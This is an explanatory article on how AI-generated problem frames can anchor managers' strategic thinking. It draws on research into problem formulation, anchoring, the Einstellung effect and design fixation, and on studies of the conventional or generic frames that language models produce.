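# Over-reliance on AI-generated frames in strategic problem solving

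## What it means to frame a strategic problem

A problem frame is a simplified model of a situation that specifies what is wrong, what causes it, and which kinds of solution count. Managers and officials constantly work from such models, mostly without writing them down, because a real situation has more parts than anyone can keep in mind. Until recently, a frame came from the person with the problem, colleagues or a hired consultant. A language model can now also produce one in seconds, and researchers have begun to ask what happens to people who read the AI's frame before forming their own. They worry that these people will look only for solutions that fit the AI's frame, even when it is wrong.

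*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes a language model as a word-prediction algorithm trained on a large body of text. The model writes its answer one word at a time. When a manager describes a business problem to it, the answer can include a diagnosis and options, even if the manager did not ask for a diagnosis. An AI-generated frame is any problem frame that a language model writes in this way.

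### The main terms, and an invented retailer

Research on problem framing lacks consistent terminology. Ananth, Baer and Deichmann (2025), in *Developing Problem Representations in Organizations*, reviewed seven separate literatures and found the research fragmented and its concepts ambiguous. Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, mention a count of at least 13 slightly different terms for finding and defining problems. Simplification is a familiar idea, however, and *How do you frame ill-defined problems* (2023) describes framing as building mental representations that simplify the problem.

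Problem formulation is the stage in which people build a frame, before they list and judge options. *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation* (Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, 2012) gives the fullest account of it. In the paper's definition, a team turns a symptom, such as a drop in profits, into several alternative statements of the problem, each clear enough about causes that a search for solutions can begin.

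Suppose a retailer's yearly profit falls from 10 million to 4 million because costs in its established business rise by 2 million and a new product line loses 4 million a year. Assume, for simplicity, that the line will never do better and that closing it would cost nothing.

| Frame | Options it brings to mind | Most it can recover | Profit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our costs are too high" | Cheaper suppliers, fewer staff hours | 2 million | 6 million |
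| "We are in a business we should leave" | Closing or selling the new line | 4 million | 8 million |
| Both together | All of the above | 6 million | 10 million |

The cost frame leads to operational options, which improve how a firm does what it already does. The other frame leads to a strategic option, which changes what the firm does or where it competes. Costs did rise, and a reader who checks the cost frame sentence by sentence will find nothing false. But the frame misdirects the search for options because it leaves out the larger cause.

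Premature framing means settling on a frame before weighing rival frames against the available evidence. The retailer's managers would be framing prematurely if they opened negotiations with suppliers on the day the annual figures came in. They would also be doing so if they closed the new line that day on a hunch, even though the hunch would be right, because the fault lies in how they chose the frame.

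Over-reliance means keeping a wrong AI-generated frame when one's own thinking or a feasible check would have led to a better one. Suppose a language model offers the retailer the cost frame and the managers keep it. If they could have gotten a breakdown of profit by product line with a phone call but didn't, they over-relied. If the accounts lumped everything together and no reasonable effort could have separated the new line's loss, they were unlucky. A manager who accepts a good frame from a model without much thought has taken a risk, but has not over-relied in this sense. An early experiment suggests how large the harm could be, though it measured task performance and did not isolate the effect of frames. BCG Henderson Institute's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* (2023) reports that people who used GPT-4, a model since far surpassed, for a business problem beyond its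 competence did 23% worse than people without it. On a creative product task, which suited the model, users did 40% better.

### Why a wrong strategic frame is hard to detect

Csaszar and colleagues write that strategic decisions have high stakes, little structure, and late, noisy feedback. Doshi, Bell and colleagues note in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (2025) that they are also often irreversible. By contrast, a shop manager who orders too few umbrellas learns of the mistake in the next wet week and orders more. Older decision-support software worked well for questions of that kind, according to *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), because the data and rules were clear. It was fragile in strategic settings, where variables are vague and cause and effect are uncertain.

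Baer and colleagues explain why the causes of a strategic problem are uncertain. Many of the variables behind it are unobservable, so managers see symptoms and have to infer the rest. The variables also affect one another, which makes it hard to foresee the effect of changing any one of them, and these interactions change over time. Managers also have no correct answer to check their own against. *A Theory of Strategic Problem Formulation* (2008), an earlier draft by the same three authors, cites a finding by Lyles and Mitroff that 90 percent of the strategic problems reported by managers of large US companies were ill-structured, meaning there was generally more than one way to formulate and solve them.

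If the retailer adopts the cost frame and carries it out perfectly, profit rises from 4 million to 6 million and the board is pleased. To see the mistake, someone would have to compare the 6 million with the 8 million that the firm would have earned under a different frame, but the accounts don't record that second figure. A competitor may also close, or rents may rise, so that the year's result has several possible explanations. The success of the savings programme may even strengthen the managers' belief that costs were the problem.

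A wrong frame can also keep a problem away from the people who would have noticed the mistake. Nickerson and Argyres (2018), in *Strategizing before strategic decision making*, state that nobody can tell whether a situation is strategic until someone has formulated the problem. Under the cost frame, the retailer's trouble looks like a job for the purchasing department, so it may never reach the people responsible for asking which businesses the firm should be in.

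### The error of the third kind

Statisticians distinguish two errors in hypothesis testing, seeing an effect that is not there and missing one that is. Kimball's *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (1957) added a third, giving the right answer to the wrong problem. He was thinking of young consultants, whose training had taught them how to analyse data but very little about how to find out what a client needed to know. He thought proper preparation would prevent many errors of this kind.

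*On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) extended the idea to problem solving in general. It defined the error as a probability, namely the chance that someone has worked out a solution to the wrong problem instead of the right one. Later versions describe the error as solving the wrong problem "precisely". That word matters because skill in analysis does not protect against the error. The retailer can calculate its savings exactly and still miss out on 4 million a year.

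The definition takes the form of a statistical quantity, but it is hard to see how anyone could calculate that quantity for a real firm. Doing so would require a list of all the possible frames and independent knowledge of which was right. Baer and colleagues observe that the total number of formulations of a complex problem is often unknown and may be unknowable. The error of the third kind is therefore better treated as the name of a danger than as a measurement. In *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, Mitroff and Silvers (2009) similarly concede that people can never be sure whether they are working on the wrong problem, although definite signals can alert them.

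Expertise is one source of the error. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* describes consultants who look at the same situation and each find a problem from their own specialty. An industrial engineer, for example, sees an inefficient flow of work materials. The error is often already in the assignment. In one real case from the 2008 draft by Baer and colleagues, a North American business school had slipping placement rankings, and interviewers complained about graduates' communication and analytic skills. The dean asked a committee for a strategy to improve those skills, but the dean and committee members did not agree on what caused the various concerns. The dean had treated one complaint as the problem before anyone had established that it explained the rankings.

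### Why teams formulate problems too narrowly

Firms usually give strategic problems to mixed teams because no single person knows enough. Baer and colleagues ask why such teams still often end up with a narrow view. They judge a team's work by its comprehensiveness, meaning the number of alternative and relevant formulations it finds for the symptoms. A formulation is relevant if it contains at least one mechanism that would produce one or more of the symptoms, but it fails if that mechanism would also produce symptoms that are absent. A general slump in demand would explain the retailer's lower profit, but it would also empty the established shops. If those are as busy as ever, the team can rule out the slump.

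Three differences among team members make a problem harder to frame, though each is also a reason to have a mixed team. Members hold different information, but they tend to discuss what everybody already knows, because shared facts are easier to communicate and sound more important when several people repeat them. At the retailer, everyone has seen the rise in costs. Perhaps one buyer knows how many customers return the new products but doesn't mention it. The team then agrees early on the first explanation everyone can accept.

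Members of a group also think in different terms. Baer and colleagues cite a study by Dearborn and Simon in which executives looked at the same data. Among those from sales, 83 percent named sales as the most important problem, compared with 29 percent of the others. People who see a problem this differently find it hard to explain themselves to one another, and trying to do so can lead to conflict and distrust.

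Members' interests also affect how a team formulates a problem. Those with much to lose argue hard, and those with little at stake let them. The manager of the new product line, for example, has a reason to talk about suppliers. Members also jump to solutions, which Baer and colleagues attribute partly to self-interest and partly to the wish to save mental effort. According to the theory, every solution implies a formulation of the problem, so whoever proposes one early limits the formulations the team goes on to consider. A list of options from a language model could plausibly narrow a discussion in the same way, even without anyone's self-interest behind it.

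Their remedy is a procedure that they call collaborative structured inquiry. The team first gathers symptoms only, and the rules forbid talk of causes or solutions. Each member writes a list alone before hearing anyone else's, the members then read out one item at a time in turn, and the group discusses every item until it reaches consensus. A second round treats causes in the same manner, still with no solutions allowed. Finally, people outside the team receive the results and add what is missing. (Baer and colleagues reserve the word "framing" for the first round, the listing of symptoms, which is a narrower use than the common one.)

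The 2012 article is theoretical. It mentions encouraging early results from organisations that used the procedure but does not report them, and it assumes, without testing, that a longer list of relevant formulations is more likely to include the root causes. It cites Lyles, who in 1981 analysed 33 case histories from large US companies and found that 75 percent of the problems had to go back to formulation after problem solving had begun. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign that managers had formulated the problem badly or not at all. That is a fair reading, but Sabbah and Li describe reframing as a normal and repeated part of defining a problem, so some managers may have gone back because they had learned from a first attempt.

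Later experiments support parts of this account. *Getting to the Root of Things* reports two, with Chinese top executives and with university students in the United States, in which a desire to be well informed did more to help people identify relevant causes when they also thought abstractly. Park, Baer and Nickerson (2025), in *Looking at the Trees to See the Forest*, found in two experiments and a correlational study that managers do better to think concretely while they collect symptoms and abstractly once they turn to causes. Both articles start from the observation that managers often overlook causes or stop at the obvious ones. This matters when judging AI-generated frames, because the alternative is often a hasty human one.

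### The argument for deliberating first

The case for caution about AI-generated frames has four premises and a recommendation:

1. The frame decides which solutions people search for.
2. People find it hard to leave the first frame they meet.
3. AI-generated frames can be wrong or generic in ways that readers miss.
4. AI help during problem formulation changes what people search for.
5. Therefore people should deliberate independently first, and then review the AI's frame critically.

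The first premise is close to true by definition, since a frame includes a view of which solutions count. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, similarly says that a problem representation "defines which classes of solutions are feasible". The second premise, that people stay inside a frame once they have it, needs evidence. It rests on research into anchoring, the pull of a first value or idea on later judgement. On the third, Csaszar and colleagues point out that language models rely on past data and so risk reproducing conventional strategies. But they also found that investors were at least as interested in business plans from a model as in those from entrepreneurs admitted to a leading accelerator. A generic frame may be adequate for an ordinary problem. The INSEAD paper's randomised trial with MBA students directly supports the fourth premise.

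Even if all four premises hold, the recommendation follows only if people who think first arrive at a better frame than the model's, or at least one different enough to reveal its faults. The second premise makes this less certain. If first frames are hard to abandon, so is the frame a person writes down alone, and a sales director who deliberates independently may well conclude that the problem is sales. Sabbah and Li argue that language models can help in such cases by offering alternative frames to people whose own search is too narrow. Independent thought also takes time, which a firm in trouble may not have. An hour of it would help the retailer's managers only if it led them to consider the new product line.

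## Why the first frame is hard to leave

Psychologists have found several ways an early idea can limit later thinking. Four are easy to confuse: numerical anchoring, the framing effect, the Einstellung effect and design fixation. Each comes from a different kind of experiment, and only some of those experiments resemble the situation of a manager who has framed a problem wrongly.

### Numerical anchoring

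In the best-known experiment on anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* in 1974, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

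People can also anchor on a number they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not far enough.

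Anchoring of this sort can distort the numbers in a strategic plan. Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment by Bar-Hillel on a bet that pays if a person draws a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 percent of the marbles are red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of winning is about 48 percent (0.9^7), yet most people preferred this bet to one with a 50 percent chance. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people started from the 90 percent and adjusted down too little. A new product also depends on a series of steps all succeeding, so planners tend to be too optimistic about it. If an AI-generated frame mentions a likely saving of 12 percent, that figure could influence a manager's own estimate in the same way.

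A frame differs from a numerical anchor. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes adjustment from an anchor as something people usually do when predicting numbers. A manager who thinks an estimate is too high can lower it by a tenth, but cannot move by degrees from "too few people know about us" to "we are selling to the wrong customers". Participants also had no reason to believe the wheel's number, whereas a frame usually comes with reasons. The wheel experiment cannot show whether those reasons make a frame easier to resist than a number, because readers can spot a bad one, or harder, because the reasons sound good.

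### The framing effect

Despite its name, the framing effect has little to do with problem frames. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1981 with a story about a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 percent chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose the gamble.

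If 400 of 600 people die, 200 live, so both groups faced the same problem, with the same cause and the same two options. The wording changed only which option they preferred. A wrong problem frame keeps the better option off the list before anyone compares options. The retailer's managers could describe lower costs as a gain or as an avoided loss, and neither wording would make them think of closing the new product line.

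### The Einstellung effect

*Einstellung* is a German word for a mental set or attitude. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a person from noticing a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with problems about water jars, which Bilalić and McLeod (2014) explain in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, a magazine article. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out exactly 100:

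1. Fill the 127-unit jar.
2. Pour from it into the 21-unit jar until that is full, which leaves 106.
3. Fill the 3-unit jar from it twice, which leaves 100.

Luchins gave people several problems that these three steps would solve. Then he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure out 20. The old method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is quicker to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Many participants did not see this and used the old method.

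The old method failed on the last kind of problem. Suppose the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The old method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, but 28 − 3 gives 25. Many of Luchins's participants said that a problem of this kind had no solution, though people who had not done the earlier problems solved it quickly. Pressure made things worse. When Luchins's team told 98 schoolchildren that their speed would affect their grades, only three found the answer.

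Expert chess players can get stuck on a familiar solution, as beginners do with water-jar puzzles. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report showing players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asking for the shorter one. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows. The other took three moves but was less familiar. Players who missed the three-move solution then saw almost the same position, with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them found the shorter solution this time.

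Chess ratings measure skill precisely, so the researchers could estimate the size of the effect. They compared strong players, who had the familiar solution in front of them, with players three standard deviations weaker, who did not.

| Stronger players | Found the short mate, familiar one present | Weaker players | Found the short mate, familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
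| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | Class C (average players) | 0% |

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar idea lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations. In an ordinary game, a player almost never loses to someone that much weaker. The first two rows support the estimate better than the third, where both groups scored zero but may still differ in ability. The effect also lasted for a while after the familiar idea was removed from the position. Experts who had first seen the position with the smothered mate took 78 seconds on average to solve the changed position, while comparable experts who started with the changed position took 37.

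In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded players' eye movements to find out why good players missed the short solution. The players said they had found the smothered mate and were looking for something faster, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on the others. Bilalić and McLeod recall that when they told players the three-move solution had been there all along, one answered, "No, it is impossible."

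The researchers explain the result as a self-reinforcing process. Recognising a situation brings to mind the knowledge for dealing with it, and that knowledge directs attention to whatever fits. The person therefore notices mostly supporting evidence and becomes more confident that the first idea was right, without feeling biased. A manager who sincerely reports having considered the alternatives may be in the same position as the chess players, so such a report is weak evidence that a search took place.

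In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave 17 experts and 17 novices four positions, each with a tempting familiar move. In one position the familiar move was good, but another was better. Eight experts and eight novices chose the familiar move. The experts who found the better one had also looked at the familiar move early on, but they gradually looked away from it. In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder, and every expert and most novices avoided it. Since only one position had a good familiar move, the comparison may partly reflect other features of that position. Still, it suggests that expertise protects people much better from a plainly bad first idea than from one that is good enough.

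### Design fixation

Design fixation differs from the Einstellung effect in where the first idea comes from. In Luchins's experiment, people had learned the method by using it, and the chess players knew the smothered mate from years of play. In a fixation experiment, the researcher supplies an example, and participants repeat its features, including its faults, when designing something new.

Jansson and Smith published the first laboratory experiments on fixation in 1991. They defined it as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer produces (quoted in *Where next for fixation*, 2017). Student designers worked alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Some received only the written brief, and others also saw a picture of an existing solution. The pictured solutions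 contained deliberate faults, some of which contradicted the brief (Crilly, *Creativity and fixation in the real world*, 2019). The brief for the coffee cup, for example, ruled out a straw or mouthpiece. Designers who had seen the pictures tended to repeat their main features, even when the experimenters told them to avoid particular ones. Crilly infers that the copying was inadvertent, since no designer would knowingly include a forbidden feature.

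Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) report in *Fixation Effects* that later attempts to repeat the result had mostly failed. In their experiment, they varied both the picture and the designers' profession. They found clear fixation only when both matched the original study, and no effect otherwise. One possible reason they discuss is that an example has more influence when it uses principles covered in the designer's training. If so, an engineer might copy an engineering solution that would not influence a graphic designer.

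The evidence for a broader tendency is better. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) asked people to imagine and sketch new members of a category, such as toys or creatures from another planet. In all three experiments, participants who first saw three examples were more likely to include features of those examples in their drawings than participants who saw none. Smith later argued in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* that first ideas can restrict the ones that follow even when they are offered only to get people started. A language model offers ideas in much the same way when a user asks it for "a few thoughts to begin with".

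Crilly describes a case, taken from the design researcher Nigel Cross, that shows what the same effect could look like outside the laboratory. The industrial designer Kenneth Grange was working on a locomotive for a new British train. The design included buffers because locomotives had always had them. Buffers help a locomotive push separate carriages around a yard, but this train's carriages would stay permanently coupled. The engineers had overlooked this because they were used to building locomotives and carriages as separate products. When Grange questioned the buffers, the chief engineer agreed that the train could do without them. Crilly warns, however, that such detailed accounts are scarce and that most evidence on fixation comes from short laboratory tasks.

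### The closest match to a wrong frame

The Einstellung effect best describes how a wrong frame could hold someone, because it explains how a person can honestly try to find an alternative and still look only where the first idea leads. Design fixation is a closer match in one respect, since the first idea comes from outside, as an AI-generated frame does. But a designer who copies a straw from an example design has copied part of a solution and may still understand the problem. Experiments on these two effects don't directly show what happens when a manager reads a wrong statement of a strategic problem.

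Bilalić and McLeod note that when a doctor takes over a patient from a colleague, the first doctor's diagnosis may keep the second from noticing details that contradict it, because accepting the diagnosis is easier than thinking the case through again. A diagnosis is a frame because it names a cause and implies a treatment. However, they offer this as an observation about medical errors, without a controlled comparison. Bilalić and colleagues also cite a 1968 experiment by Brown in which people tried to recall the names of American states. Those who received some of the names as examples recalled fewer than those who received none. A list from someone else can therefore make it harder for people to recall what they already know. For the same reason, a manager who reads four causes from a language model may fail to think of a fifth that would otherwise have come to mind.

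### What a frame leaves out: a case with four choices

Strategy research explains more precisely how a frame limits the search for solutions. Csaszar and colleagues treat combining several people's judgements, search and representation as the three main mental processes in strategic decisions. *Looking Forward and Looking Backward* (Gavetti and Levinthal, 2000) models the relation between search and representation. In the model, a strategy is a set of choices that affect one another, so the value of each depends on the rest. The manager's frame contains only some of these choices.

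In this invented example, a language school makes 40,000 a year and wants to make more. It has to decide whether to lower its prices, whether to advertise more, whether to teach online, and whether to sell courses to employers instead of private students. These four yes-or-no choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible strategies. The table shows the yearly profit from each, in thousands.

| | Classroom, private students | Classroom, employers | Online, private students | Online, employers | Row average |
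|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and adverts unchanged | 40 | 30 | 30 | **100** | 50 |
| More adverts | 35 | 30 | 35 | 60 | 40 |
| Lower prices | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Lower prices and more adverts | 70 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

The choices interact, so lower prices and adverts work together but not separately. Lower prices alone reduce profit, because existing students pay less and nobody else hears about the offer. Adverts alone fail because people who see them find the school too expensive. Similarly, employers do not want to send staff across town to a classroom, and private students can find cheaper online courses elsewhere, but employers will pay full price for lessons that staff can take at their desks. This last combination is the best strategy and earns 100,000.

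Now suppose the director adopts the frame "too few local people know about us or can afford us". This frame contains only prices and adverts, so the director sees four strategies, one for each row. In Gavetti and Levinthal's model, a manager judges each visible combination by its average over everything that the frame leaves out. If P stands for profit, and 1 and 0 for yes and no to the four choices in the order given above, the value the director sees in lower prices with more adverts is:

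[P(1,1,0,0) + P(1,1,0,1) + P(1,1,1,0) + P(1,1,1,1)] / 4 = (70 + 60 + 60 + 50) / 4 = 60

The other rows average 50, 40 and 30, so the director lowers prices and advertises more. The school still teaches private students in a classroom, and its profit rises from 40,000 to 70,000. A director who ignored the hidden choices and compared only the first column would make the same decision.

In the model, the firm then learns from experience by changing one choice at a time and keeping any change that helps. For the school, every such change lowers profit from its current 70,000. Dropping the adverts reduces it to 30,000, restoring the old prices to 35,000, and either teaching online or selling to employers to 60,000. A cautious director therefore keeps the current strategy, although the best one differs from it in all four choices.

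A different frame of the same size would have led there. "We offer the wrong kind of course to the wrong customers" contains the other two choices and groups the table by column. The four column averages, from left to right, are 43.75, 35, 38.75 and 62.5. A director with this frame would teach employers' staff online, leave prices and adverts alone, and earn 100,000. Both frames leave out half of the choices, so the loss came from which half the first frame left out. Csaszar and Levinthal's *Mental Representation and the Discovery of New Strategies* (2016) models this problem with managers who search among frames as well as among the choices within a frame, and who must decide how much effort to give each.

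The numbers are invented, and the example works only because the choices affect one another. If lower prices always added or subtracted the same sum, whatever else the school did, the director could settle each question separately. Changing one thing at a time would then lead to the best strategy from any starting point. A narrow frame is dangerous to the extent that the choices it leaves out affect the ones it includes. The model also assumes that the director knows the true average for each row. Real managers have to guess, and a frame may mislead them even about the choices it includes.

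### Whether AI output causes fixation

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 people sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. Some used an AI image generator, some could search for images online, and the rest had no support. Those with the image generator stayed closer to the example, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original than those of people without support. The study used an earlier generation of image models. It also measured fixation on an example that the researchers had supplied, so it does not show that people became attached to the AI's own first idea. Perhaps they described the example in their prompts and the generator produced new versions of it.

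A later paper, *Inkspire* (2025), which presents a sketching tool for designers, reviews experiments on the question and finds that their results conflict. Generative AI often helps people produce more ideas, which should help them move away from the first. But in one study it describes, people rated the AI's ideas as less valuable, and the researchers suspected that the ideas were too similar or did not fit the problem well. In another, designers preferred an image-generating system and explored more creative ideas with it. The kind of tool and how people use it may therefore matter more than whether AI is involved.

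A frame may be harder to leave when it looks finished. *Inkspire* treats highly detailed images as a possible cause of fixation and shows designers rougher versions, which are meant to encourage changes. Something similar could apply to text, since a language model normally states a frame in complete, confident prose, even when a person with the same information would have written a few tentative notes. The evidence on images does not show whether readers would depart more readily from the notes, so this would need to be tested with text.

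*Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) applies the idea of fixation to text and image models themselves, and asks how a model's repetition affects the people who develop ideas with it. If a model repeats itself, asking it for another suggestion may not help the user leave the first frame. The second answer may be a variation on the first, but the user has now seen two ideas and may believe that the search was wide. In the language school, a model that proposed a discount for new students and then a poster campaign would have kept the director within the same frame.

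All of this research concerns products and pictures, where people can see that a design resembles an example. Researchers need to test separately how AI help affects the way people frame a business problem. The result may depend on whether people think about the problem before or after they consult the model.

### Why an early frame can help

An obvious objection to this argument is that nobody can search without a frame. The language school has 16 possible strategies, but a firm with ten yes-or-no choices would have 1,024, and one with twenty would have more than a million. A firm could not try them all, and without a frame it would not know where to begin.

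The school's own case supports the objection. Suppose the director had no frame and tried one change at a time. Lower prices alone would cut profit from 40,000 to 30,000, more adverts alone would cut it to 35,000, and online teaching or a switch to employers would cut it to 30,000. The director would give up and stay at 40,000. The narrow frame about prices and adverts showed that the two changes could work together, which was worth 30,000 a year. Gavetti and Levinthal also found in their simulations that even a crude picture of the situation was a powerful guide for the firm's first steps and usefully limited what it tried afterwards.

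Bilalić and colleagues also regard the mechanism behind the Einstellung effect as mostly a blessing, because without it people would have to treat every situation as new. It often makes no sense to look for a better solution when a good one is available, and in complicated situations people may be unable to find the best one anyway. Crilly's review of case studies finds that successful designers often develop a few concepts, or even a single one, in depth rather than starting with a long list of alternatives. However, these designers are well known because their ideas worked, and those who pursued a single bad idea just as persistently are less likely to appear in a case study. The review also notes that successful designers tended to see the problem in a new way, so the concept they developed was often not the conventional one.

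The objection is a good argument against delaying framing until all the facts are in. It also counts in favour of AI help, since a manager with no idea where to start may benefit greatly from a mediocre frame. But it does not justify stopping at the first frame. The director who settled for 70,000 did better than a director with no frame would have, but worse than one who had compared two. Whether a second frame is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes to find and how much the first one leaves out, and the director cannot know the latter in advance.

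Changing frames also gets harder with time. Gavetti and Levinthal point out that a firm that adopts a new frame can lose practical knowledge it gained under the old one. Before the school prints the new price list, the director can compare the two frames in an afternoon. After two years of discounts and advertising, the school's staff would be good at filling classrooms but have little idea how to deal with a personnel department.

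## What kind of frames language models produce

If people find a first frame hard to leave, its quality matters a great deal. To test whether AI-generated frames can be wrong or generic in ways that readers miss, researchers have to judge the frames themselves, separately from their effect on the options people list for themselves. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* examined that effect with 305 MBA students. The likely fault in a frame depends on how the user asks. A user who describes a problem without stating a frame may get the conventional one, while a user who states a wrong frame may get it back, worked out in detail.

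### Why models tend towards the conventional diagnosis

McBride's *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) argues that language models are good at expressing the centre of what people have written about a topic. During training, a model learns frequent patterns quickly and gives them heavy weight, while rare ideas have little influence. When the model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a few words receive most of the total. A sampling rule then usually discards the unlikely words before the model picks one. McBride writes that if 90 percent of the training text named Shakespeare as the author of *Hamlet* and 10 percent named Marlowe, a model on default settings would almost always answer Shakespeare.

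The rule for choosing a model's next words can exclude a possible diagnosis. Suppose a model completing the sentence "The retailer's profit fell because of" assigns a probability of 70 percent to high costs, 25 percent to weak marketing and 5 percent to a failing product line. One common rule keeps the most likely continuations until they add up to a threshold, such as 90 percent, and drops the rest. Costs and marketing together make 95 percent, so only they remain, with new probabilities of 74 percent (70/95) and 26 percent (25/95). The model will never name the product line, however often a manager repeats the question. Real models choose one word at a time, so the effect is less clear-cut. The probabilities also depend on the prompt, so mentioning that the firm launched a new line last year would make that explanation more likely.

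A conventional diagnosis is often a sensible guess, because many problems have common causes. But people also write more about some ideas because they are fashionable. Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina tested how this affects strategic advice, and published their results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study from the University of Duisburg-Essen, reports that they gave seven leading models seven strategic dilemmas, each with two options, such as whether to centralise or decentralise. They varied the wording of the questions and the kind of company, from start-ups to conglomerates. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they ran 15,000 simulations and that the models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

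On most of the dilemmas, the models made largely the same choices whatever the company's circumstances. Almost all the models preferred standing out from competitors to competing on low cost, helping workers with AI to replacing them, and the long term to the short term. Detailed descriptions of the company weakened these preferences only modestly. The models differed notably only on whether to explore new business or exploit existing strengths, where ChatGPT leaned towards exploring. The researchers call such advice "trendslop" and attribute it to the pleasant associations that words like "augmentation" have in business writing.

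The study is indirect evidence about frames, since a choice between two given options comes after someone has framed the problem. The questions had no correct answers, so a constant preference is a fault only if the companies needed different strategies. Some probably did, given how varied they were, but the study does not give an error rate. It does suggest that a second model is a poor check on the first, because models that share a preference will agree even when that preference is wrong.

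When the researchers did not force a choice, the models often recommended both options. The University of Duisburg-Essen summary treats this as a warning sign, because mixed strategies blur a firm's priorities. That is reasonable when the options conflict, as they do for a firm that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive. But the retailer does best by both cutting costs and closing the new line, so recommending both can be right.

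### Frames that designers made with a model

Design researchers Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the quality of frames more directly in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*. They illustrate reframing with a building where employees complain about slow lifts. Faster lifts would be unsafe, but if the problem is that waiting is frustrating, a designer can improve the waiting area instead.

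The researchers recruited people with design experience online and kept 280 of them after removing careless responses and people who had not used the model as instructed. Each participant received one of three problems. In one, the staff of a growing office want to keep having lunch together but can no longer agree on where to go. Participants wrote two new frames in a fixed format that named the original problem, a new way of seeing it and a direction for solutions. Of the 280, 62 worked without AI and 218 used GPT-4o in one of three ways:

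- 72 pressed a button to get finished frames.
- 88 got help with each stage of a nine-step reframing method, such as identifying the people affected.
- 58 chatted with the model as they liked.

Fifteen designers who had done well in a quiz on reframing then rated the frames for novelty and usefulness, without knowing how each participant had worked. Their ratings did not differ significantly between frames made with and without the model, or among the four ways of working. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the model may still have helped or harmed a little. Users gave the model average scores of 61 to 65 on a scale where 50 to 90 indicates good support for creative work, so they found it helpful even though their frames were not rated significantly better. Still, 93 of the 218 said they had difficulty building on its ideas, most often because the ideas were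 not novel. One participant complained that the model did not understand why the shared lunches mattered or that people wanted to keep them casual.

Shin and colleagues also conclude that the model widened the gap between more and less competent designers. Among people who used it, those who had answered at least three of five quiz questions correctly wrote frames that raters judged 12.5 percent more novel than the others'. Among people who worked alone, the difference was not significant, but only 18 of them had passed the quiz, too few to detect a moderate gap reliably. A gap can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two gaps are the same size, so showing that they differ requires comparing them directly.

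The experiment measured what people submitted after working with the model, and they may have improved its frames or made them worse. A frame can also be novel without being correct. Telling a retailer to leave a business that loses money is not original, yet that frame is worth 4 million a year. The raters' usefulness scores are closer to what a manager needs, but the lunch problem has no hidden cause to check a frame against.

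### Fluent answers to incomplete questions

A language model writes finished paragraphs whether or not it has the information it needs, so a frame that omits a cause still looks complete. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* describes an experiment on this with 30 business scenarios, each with three deliberate ambiguities. Management academics supplied the missing answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gave advice on three versions of each scenario, with three, one or none of the ambiguities left in.

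One scenario concerned the launch of an AI companion on which test users had become emotionally dependent. The company's constitution prohibited features that create dependency, but an investor demanded as much daily use as possible. The model recommended launching with limits and warnings, partly because this would suit the "likely outcomes" of an upcoming AI safety summit, although it had no information about what the summit would decide. After the academics filled in the missing information, including what regulators would do, the model recommended the same course just as confidently. The model's guess had been good, but a manager who read only the first answer could not have known it was a guess.

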